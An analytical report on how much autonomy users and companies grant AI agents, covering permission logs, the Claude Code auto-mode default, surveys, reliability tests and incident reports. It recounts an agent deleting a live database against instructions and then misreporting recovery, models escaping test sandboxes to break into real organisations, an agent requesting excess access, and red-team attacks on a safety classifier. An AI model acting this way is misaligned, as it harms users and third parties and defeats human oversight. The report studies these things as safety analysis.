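Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures freedom by who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the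 execution decisions. A user message set off around ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than a hundred.

This division of labour is close to level four of ExxonMobil's authorisation scale, at which unattended operation begins. It also depends on how well users know the subject. A novice's message set off about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. Anthropic found the same gap within every kind of work, so experts' choice of tasks doesn't explain it. An expert can describe a task precisely enough for the agent to proceed, and can probably recognise a wrong result more quickly. If so, some of the freedom agents get comes from their users' skill and would not follow automatically from a better model.

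The Claude Code figures in both studies cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types instructions. They exclude agents that another program starts, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity. These agents get the least human attention, so both studies probably understate the amount of unattended work.

### How a default changes what users permit

Figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 show that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice because a Python program can run other commands. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about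 five percentage points every five weeks.

Users had ways besides rules to avoid the prompts. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic suspects that many users were clicking without reading, and in an experiment it commissioned, most of 1,053 paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. They may have paid more attention to plans because there were fewer of them or because a plan is easier to judge than a line of code. Plans may also have needed changes more often.

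On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would run in auto mode by default from 14 August. In this mode, an automated check called a classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. People who had set a different default kept it, although some got a prompt inviting them to switch.

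The new default replaced a mixture of habits, from very strict to very loose, with one intermediate setting. Users who had approved every command now approved hardly any, while those who had been running with all checks off and accepted auto mode now had a classifier that could block commands. Auto mode also ignores the broadest rules that users had written, including those that allow any Python program.

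In an update on 22 October, Anthropic extended auto mode beyond coding to most Claude apps on the same three plans, starting the following week. In August it had planned to make auto mode the default in Claude Code for Enterprise and API customers within about a month, after giving administrators time to review it. In October it promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. Administrators can set a default for the whole company or turn auto mode off.

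An AI company can act much like a certifying authority when it chooses a product's default settings. When the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft for two pilots, airlines rely on its judgement rather than repeat its tests. Most people probably treat a default setting the same way, as a sign that someone competent has checked it. Anthropic tested auto mode by trying to defeat it, hiring outside firms to do the same, and comparing real sessions with and without it. It then changed the default for every new session on three plans, a week after announcing the decision. The process took less than five months from the preview in March, whereas Sedasys waited about four years for approval after the FDA's panel had backed it.

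The comparison fails in several ways. Anthropic was judging its own product and benefits when people use it more. It reports that people in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose the mode early may already have been more productive. A certifying authority can also forbid things, whereas a default leaves the choice to users, who could run Claude Code unattended before August and can still insist on approving every step. Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems.

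Defaults may also matter less than the comparison implies. By June, most users had switched off the old default's approval prompts at least once, so for them the new default mainly matched what they were already doing. It probably made the largest difference to the remaining 38%, who had never switched off the prompts. If few of those users later went back to manual approval, they may have been content with the new default or may never have noticed the change, and only the first would be a decision to trust the agent.

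An AI company can change agents' permissions for all its customers with an update, and could reverse the change just as quickly. Older machines had no close equivalent. Otis could not change the elevators in every building overnight, so each owner had to decide separately and pay for the work. Individual users of agents therefore only partly decide for themselves, because the company selling the agent often makes the first decision for them. Unlike a regulator, that company gains when the agent does more.

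Employers can make the same sort of decision for their staff. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. At Gusto, a payroll company, engineers tired of prompts had been moving towards skipping the checks entirely, and the company adopted auto mode to stop this. The classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

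### Personal agents with access to accounts

Consumer agents provide evidence about users who are not programmers. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), it can send an email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on its user's behalf. In *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, Albergotti (2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command.

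CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, or roughly 3% of the two countries' adults. Little therefore stood in the way of getting an agent, but account numbers don't measure how many people let one act alone. Some may never have connected an inbox, and others may read every message before it goes out.

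OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, arrived later in September for subscribers to its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended it to the $20 Plus plan. Keverenge (2026) explains in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can look through apartment listings for days or watch an internet bill for a price rise. With permission, it can log in to websites with saved passwords. In the United States it can go through an online checkout, but the user has to approve every purchase.

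A Dot can search, read and monitor unattended, but it needs the user's consent to spend money. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices, checks the shop's refund policy, and waits for approval before asking for the money. Office elevators went through a similar stage under signal control, when the machine drove the car and the operator worked the doors. This division is sensible as long as the consequential actions are rare, because a user who approves two purchases a week can read both requests, while a programmer who faces a hundred prompts a day can hardly read them all.

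The spread of Dots also shows that agents, like older machines, need capital. The AI company supplies most of it, but a shortage can still keep users waiting. When Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, asked why only Pro subscribers had Dots at first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help everyone learn how people used them. The wider release came about two months later, and OpenAI says greater efficiency made it possible.

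Dots reached the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland only in December because regulatory approvals took extra time, according to Ortiz. This delay was also about two months, far shorter than in the historical cases where a regulator had a veto. But the approvals only made the product available. They did not determine what a Dot may do in fields with their own licensing rules, such as medicine or law.

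OpenAI has also enabled Dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. Anthropic moved its individual customers first and gave companies longer. AI companies can therefore change the default for businesses too, and even a cautious business will get the new default if its administrators leave the settings alone.

### What executives report

Company surveys suggest more caution, although the details of the best-known one are hard to trust. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August survey in which the technology news site VentureBeat asked whether companies let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. Among respondents whose companies use autonomous agents, 56% said they already allowed some such changes or were building systems to allow them within a year, down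 from 75% in July. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The 56% includes both respondents who already allowed unreviewed changes (32%) and those who were working towards it (24%). The first group allowed them only for certain low-risk agents or changes, and the second group's plans could easily slip. The sample was also small. Of the 140 respondents, 16% did not use autonomous agents, so the 32% represents fewer than 40 people.

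VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of its readers and panel members each month, and respondents chose whether to take part. In August, 53% of them had the final say over buying AI, against 44% in July. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among these final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the different mix of respondents doesn't fully explain the fall. But this comparison accounts only for buying authority, and the two groups may also have differed in industry, company size or experience with agents.

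Other answers suggest that the July and August surveys reached different mixes of companies. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, and companies seldom change their software that fast. Spending plans hardly changed. The share of respondents who expected spending on human review to grow more than any other reliability spending was 31% in July and 30% in August. A sudden return to human review would probably have raised that figure, although a company can keep its existing reviewers without spending more on them.

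VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published on 23 July, reports that two thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards allowing them. This figure may come from an earlier survey, or from the July survey with a total that includes companies without agents. Including such companies in the August total would lower that month's figure from 56% to 47%, so the choice of denominator alone can make a difference of nine points.

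Executives have reason to be cautious about reliability. In August, among respondents whose companies test agents before releasing them, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests in the previous year and then failed in front of a customer. If the tests are this poor, some of the human review that companies keep is a response to capability delay and will end when the agents or the tests improve.

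Companies outside software are stricter still. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May survey of 60 senior technology executives at American firms with revenues of at least $1 billion. Every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. No company fully allowed an agent to act on its own. Five percent of retailers let an agent act with human approval, and 15% of construction firms gave agents no access at all. If the 60 firms were split evenly among the three industries, those percentages represent one retailer and three construction firms.

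The wholesale firms used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey, more than retailers or builders did, and three quarters of them used it to draft contracts and proposals. PYMNTS also found that they were the most likely to name semi-autonomous AI as their five-year goal. Since they already used the technology widely, their caution looks more like permission delay than purchase delay. But the survey didn't establish that an agent could have handled their orders as well as their staff did. If it couldn't, there may be no automation lag to measure.

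Surveys by software vendors show the same mix of ambition and reluctance. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) describes one by Riverbed, which sells tools for monitoring computer networks. Nine in ten of the IT managers and technology leaders surveyed wanted agents to power autonomous IT operations within two years, yet 77% said their organisation did not want AI to make operational decisions without human approval. Respondents may want autonomous operations but not yet trust agents to run them, or they may understand "autonomous" loosely enough to include a system that asks for approval first.

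Another vendor, Dynatrace, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that 13% of organisations rely only on fully autonomous agents. The 69% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's finding that a person was involved in 73% of tool calls. Anthropic counted single actions, dozens of which may go into one decision, and included cases where a person gave the original instruction and checked nothing afterwards.

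Official statistics can't settle the matter, because the Census Bureau's figure for American employers counts any use of AI, supervised or not.

### Why the logs and the surveys disagree

The table compares the main figures. Several could be accurate at once because they concern different people, work and decisions.

| Source | People | Work | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Users of Claude Code | Mostly programming | Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% for new users, over 40% for the most experienced |
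| Anthropic, June 2026 | Users of Claude Code | Mostly programming | Users who had ever skipped prompts for shell commands | 62% |
| Plumb, August 2026 | VentureBeat readers and panel members whose companies use agents | Changes to live systems | Companies that already allow some changes without human review | 32% |
| PYMNTS, May 2026 | Executives at large American firms | Wholesale, retail and construction | Companies that fully allow agents to act alone | None |
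| Kobie, October 2026 | IT managers and technology leaders | IT operations | Organisations unwilling to let AI make operational decisions without approval | 77% |

Logs and surveys can both be correct and still give very different figures for unattended work, because logs count activity and surveys count companies. Suppose that nine companies allow their agents only to look things up, and that each makes 100 agent calls a day. A tenth company lets its agents work alone and makes 10,000 calls a day. A survey would show that 10% of companies allow unattended work, while logs would show that 92% of calls are unattended. A government worried about accidents should care more about the logs, because harm depends on how much agents do, but the survey would be more useful for judging whether unattended operation has become normal.

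Anthropic's records mostly concern code, which a programmer can test, compare with the old version and throw away. Mistakes in other kinds of work, such as ordering a warehouse full of the wrong goods, can be harder to undo. Anthropic says that trust could grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's answer may take a lot of effort.

Even within software, approving each step an agent takes is a separate decision from approving the release. The car-technology company Nuro has agents that do research overnight in auto mode and hand finished code to people for review in the morning. In Anthropic's logs, such a session would count as running without approvals. Nuro's answer to VentureBeat's survey would depend on how the code was then released, and a company that always reviewed code before release would count as cautious. Programmers may therefore have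 stopped supervising agents' work even though their employers still control what is released.

Executives describe policy, which may not match what their staff do, and they don't usually hear when an employee clicks "don't ask again". A survey of company policy would have missed that Gusto's engineers were moving towards skipping permission checks because they were tired of the prompts. Kobie reports that people with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI, whereas Anthropic found that the most experienced users gave it the most freedom. The two findings are compatible, since a person can distrust agents in general and still trust a particular agent with a familiar job.

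The organisations that publish these figures also have commercial interests in the results. Anthropic sells agents, and its evidence that users want fewer prompts supports a product decision it had reasons to make. Riverbed and Dynatrace sell software that monitors automated systems, which is worth more to customers who are nervous about those systems. These interests don't make the figures false, but they probably influence which questions each company asks and which answers it highlights.

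To measure the permission delay properly, a researcher would need one company's logs and written policy for the same task over several years. The logs would show when staff stopped checking, and the policy would show when the company allowed them to stop. If staff stopped before they were allowed to, the official date would make the delay look longer than it was. This could easily happen with agents, though it could hardly have happened at AT&T, where no operator could replace the switchboard with a machine on her own.

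## Experiments on agents' reliability and on whether people notice their errors

Logs and surveys record how much freedom people give agents, but not whether the agents are ready for it. Testing the agents helps to show how much of people's restraint comes from agents not yet being capable enough. It is also useful to test the people who review agents' work, because reviewers who miss an agent's mistakes can't easily judge whether it is ready.

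### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on tasks of very different lengths and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a curve fitted to the model's results gives it an even chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, and agents usually finish much faster than people, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent worked alone for 27 hours.

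The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

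This comes close to meeting the feasibility standard, which requires real conditions, but most of METR's tasks are self-contained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR timed knew as little about the background as a new employee would. Someone who had worked on the same software for years would be harder for an agent to match.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for unattended work. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work wrote in a January note published by METR (2026) that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors have serious consequences and the results are hard to check.

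METR's curve shows how demanding 98% is. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released early in the year. METR's 80% horizon for the best model at about that time was 70 minutes. Together these figures imply a b of about 0.6, and a curve with that b reaches 98% only for tasks of about one minute.

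The one-minute figure is an illustration, because METR has too few tasks to measure that part of the curve. According to its January note, estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. Even the 12-hour figure was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The rate of progress is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, whereas errors in the human task times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

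Giving an agent shorter tasks may not make it more reliable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how difficult a task was for the models. If an employer divides a half-hour job into two-minute pieces, each piece may therefore be nearly as likely to fail as the whole job.

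Choosing the right tasks may work better. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could safely have let it do the first group unsupervised, but only if they could identify those tasks beforehand.

### Agents on real work

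Agents do worse on the work of the companies that build them than METR's figures suggest. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on OpenAI's own study, *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. With a failure rate that high even at an AI company, where agents face few other obstacles, engineers have good reason to review agents' code.

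*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal results with projections from METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal horizons are roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, based on other ratios in the article.

The comparison exaggerates the gap if some of the companies' tasks were impossible as specified, an objection Naam also addresses. If nobody could have completed 15% of them, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which is a much stricter test than METR's. Still, a lot of the tasks would have to be impossible to explain a 33-fold difference. The projections are also extrapolations from a general index of model ability, so Naam isn't comparing two measurements of the same tasks.

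METR's newer tests suggest one reason for the gap. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train them on millions of attempts. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on work that is hard to score, but the slower progress there matters because an agent that manages projects or advises clients would do a lot of such work.

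### Getting the same task right every time

An agent that works alone has to succeed repeatedly, often on slightly different versions of the same request. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to answer all the variants in a group correctly across repeated tries, the same five averaged 86%. The best scored 92%, and the weakest of the 18 scored much lower.

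Part of this fall is arithmetic. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Likewise, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. Real agents can do better because they sometimes notice a mistake and fix it.

The test was hard on the models because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, which matters little to an agent that works mainly with text. The test also used single questions rather than jobs done with tools. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents fail at work. But the test does show that a model can look almost perfect on one try and still be unreliable.

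In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can issue refunds or change bookings. They used the 26 τ-bench tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail at random.

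One of their measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the score measures whether its owner knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose a good deal. Agents coped well with broken tools but could fail when someone rephrased a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Serious violations of the airline's rules were rare and became rarer. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

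The agents' estimates of their own success improved on average, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which answers were wrong. That ability would greatly help an owner decide what to review. Suppose an agent makes errors in 100 of 1,000 tasks and asks for help with 200 of them. If those 200 include 90 of the errors, a person can check only those, and just 1.25% of the other 800 will be wrong. If the agent chooses the 200 at random, 10% of the unchecked work will be wrong, and the owner has to keep checking everything.

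Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which completes 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They compare this with safety-critical engineering, where the American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Tests of agents can't show reliability close to that level. Even if an agent succeeded in all five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 2%, assuming the 130 runs were independent.

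### How much of the restraint is a capability delay

These experiments weaken the claim that agents are already ready for far more autonomy than their owners allow. In much work outside software, and in some difficult software work, people who review everything an agent does are probably responding to real unreliability. The same may be true of many of the wholesalers and builders that limit agents to looking things up. An automation lag has more plausibly begun for routine code, because automatic tests catch many errors and programmers can reverse the rest. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter for an ordinary office job, which is to have agents and employees each do the whole job for several months under the same conditions.

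A capability delay could end quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. A company that had good reasons to reject an agent last winter could be wrong to reject its successor this winter. The results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest slower progress, though part of the difference comes from the definitions. For example, an agent that used to fail the same half of its tasks every time and now always completes all of them is more useful but no more consistent.

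### People who approve dangerous commands

The case for keeping human review depends on reviewers catching errors. Anthropic tested whether they do before it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They approved or rejected the agent's commands as they worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

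Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers caught commands the check missed, and vice versa, so the full overlap between the two can be calculated.

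| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A person who reviewed only the commands that the automated check had let through would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, or about 5%. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

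The review inequality earlier assumed a 50-cent review and one $2,000 error per 1,000 actions. With those figures, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors prevents an average loss of 27 cents per action, but only about one cent when the review follows the automated check. An owner who bears the whole loss should then stop paying for review, even though the agent still makes dangerous mistakes.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habit is a likely explanation, but each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

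Using a single dangerous command makes the test more realistic, since most of an agent's commands are harmless. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A test with many dangerous commands would probably have overstated how well the reviewers catch them in real use.

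The study has other limits. The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer whose company's customer records are at stake may read more carefully. Anthropic sells the agent and developed the automated check, and it used the result to justify a change that makes its product more convenient. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the study. That number matters because a useless check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. An independent replication with employees working on their own code would be much better evidence.

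Records from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

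The automated check makes mistakes too. The safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to defeat it, and the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the miss rate on ordinary work may differ.

Some dangerous actions look reasonable at a quick read. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. An automated check compared the request with the role and blocked it. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to know what the role allowed and remember exactly what the employee had asked for.

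### What people do after they see a machine err

People who do notice a machine's mistake can overreact to it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave this tendency its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do from their applications, and could then base a cash bonus on either a human forecaster's predictions or a statistical model's. Some had first watched the model make predictions and seen how far off each one was. They were less willing to rely on it than those who had not watched, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

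In 2018, the three researchers reported a partial remedy. Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. A programmer who can interrupt an agent has similar control, which may help explain why experienced Claude Code users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often.

Dietvorst and colleagues told their participants the right answer after each prediction, but a person using an agent seldom gets such clear feedback. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied this situation in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) by having 248 people use agents for simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much the user took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good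 and users got involved where necessary, but users easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely looked plausible.

The two experiments are compatible because people punish a machine only for errors they notice. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Someone with that concern can still approve a wrong answer if nothing about it looks wrong.

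Regular use doesn't always correct false impressions either. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown can't be used to predict the effect of current agents. The misjudgement is still relevant, because the programmers were experts assessing their own work.

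How much autonomy people give an agent may therefore depend on how noticeable its errors are as well as how many it makes. Users could lose trust in an agent that visibly breaks a website once a month but keep trusting one that enters a wrong figure in the accounts every week.

### Silent errors and loud ones

People learn of a train collision within minutes. Investigators can establish what happened, and the railway can return to manual driving the next day, as the Washington Metro did in 2009. But a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may harm nobody for months and then lead to a bad decision that people blame on something else.

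People have made the same kind of silent mistake without AI. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on government debt and growth. A formula in their spreadsheet left five countries out of an average. Thousands of people had read the paper by 2013, when Thomas Herndon, a graduate student who had obtained the original file, and two colleagues publicised the error along with other criticisms of the method.

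Faults in physical machines are easier to notice than faults in software, but only as a matter of degree. The faulty track circuit in Washington had been failing to detect trains for days before the collision, and nobody had acted on it. Software failures can also be obvious, as when an agent deletes a company's database. But a persistent fault in a physical machine tends to end in an accident that nobody can overlook. Many faults in an agent's work never cause such an obvious failure, and some real incidents were discovered only long afterwards.

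Silent errors can shorten a permission delay because they remove a reason to withhold permission. An owner who never hears of a mistake sees only the time saved. A mistake that nobody traces to the agent also does little harm to the person who approved its use, so it lowers b in the review inequality, the share of the loss that the decider bears. The losses still occur, but they fall on customers or colleagues who may not know the cause. People who grant permission this way do so early and for poor reasons, and they could withdraw it after a single publicised discovery of an error.

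Unnoticed errors can also prolong the delay for a careful owner, because they make it harder to learn from experience when an agent can be trusted with more freedom. If an agent completes 300 independent tasks without a serious error, and its owner would have noticed any error, the owner can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the owner notices only 13.6% of errors, the share noticed in Anthropic's experiment, 300 tasks without a noticed error show only that the rate is below about 7%. If the owner notices 5% of errors, the limit is about 20%. An owner who notices 13.6% of errors would need about 2,200 tasks without a noticed error to reach the 1% limit.

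Most users will treat 300 apparently successful tasks as 300 successes and relax their checking. Hospitals, banks and other organisations that have to justify their decisions are more likely to realise how little a clean record proves, and to keep reviewing the agent's work. Poor error visibility could therefore widen the gap in adoption between individual users and cautious institutions, even when the same agent works equally well for both.

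A paid audit would give better evidence. A company could pick 300 finished tasks at random and have experts redo or thoroughly check each one, which would test the 1% limit without anyone watching the agent's every step. The cost would be small for a large employer, but few people with a $20 subscription would bother. The AI company could more easily do it for them because it can compare many customers' sessions and record every action its automated check blocks, though it has a commercial interest in the results.

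## Incident reports and whether accidents shorten or lengthen the delay

An accident can speed up automation or set it back, depending largely on whether people blame a human or a machine. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Federal investigators found that the commuter train's driver had been texting. Within five weeks, the United States had a law requiring many railways to install positive train control, an automatic braking system. Railways later cited this system as a reason to run trains with smaller crews. The Washington Metro collision nine months after the Los Angeles crash set automation back because the automatic system was at fault.

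Accidents blamed on human error will probably do little to speed the adoption of agents. Most agents do office work, where human mistakes are common but rarely kill anyone or make the news. If a clerk pays the wrong supplier, the employer may buy better software, but no legislature will order every other company to do the same. Evidence against relying on human reviewers can also come from experiments rather than accidents. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command.

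In the best-known incidents involving agents, the agent did something it shouldn't have. The companies that made or tested the agents have reacted most, and regulators have done much less.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a business community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It also wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it.

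Replit's chief executive apologised within days. The company began separating the agents' development databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan but not carry it out. No regulator ordered these changes. In September, less than two months after the deletion, Replit released a new version of the agent and advertised that it could work alone for up to 200 minutes.

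Replit therefore restricted what the agent could reach, but let it work unsupervised for longer. The two changes are compatible because an agent that can't touch live data needs less supervision. The accident may have shortened the delay before unattended operation by prompting Replit to build a safeguard it should already have had.

### Break-ins during safety tests

AI companies disclosed more serious incidents in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of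 real organisations on three occasions. The models were instructed to break into a simulated network and told that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

In the most damaging case, a model accessed several hundred rows of real data in a company's database. Another model published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed in the hour or so before the hosting site automatically removed it. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing the report, and neither had noticed anything.

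On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In this case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. CNN reported later in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

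Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it started searching. It also paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the cybersecurity tests and most of the training had restarted, but some high-risk training was still waiting for manual review. The company had added an automated check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers of its unreleased models to keep the models off the internet by default, to confirm this before every test, and to tell each model what it may and may not attack.

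The pause in testing lasted less than six weeks. It affected work inside the company and at its partners, but customers kept their existing permissions.

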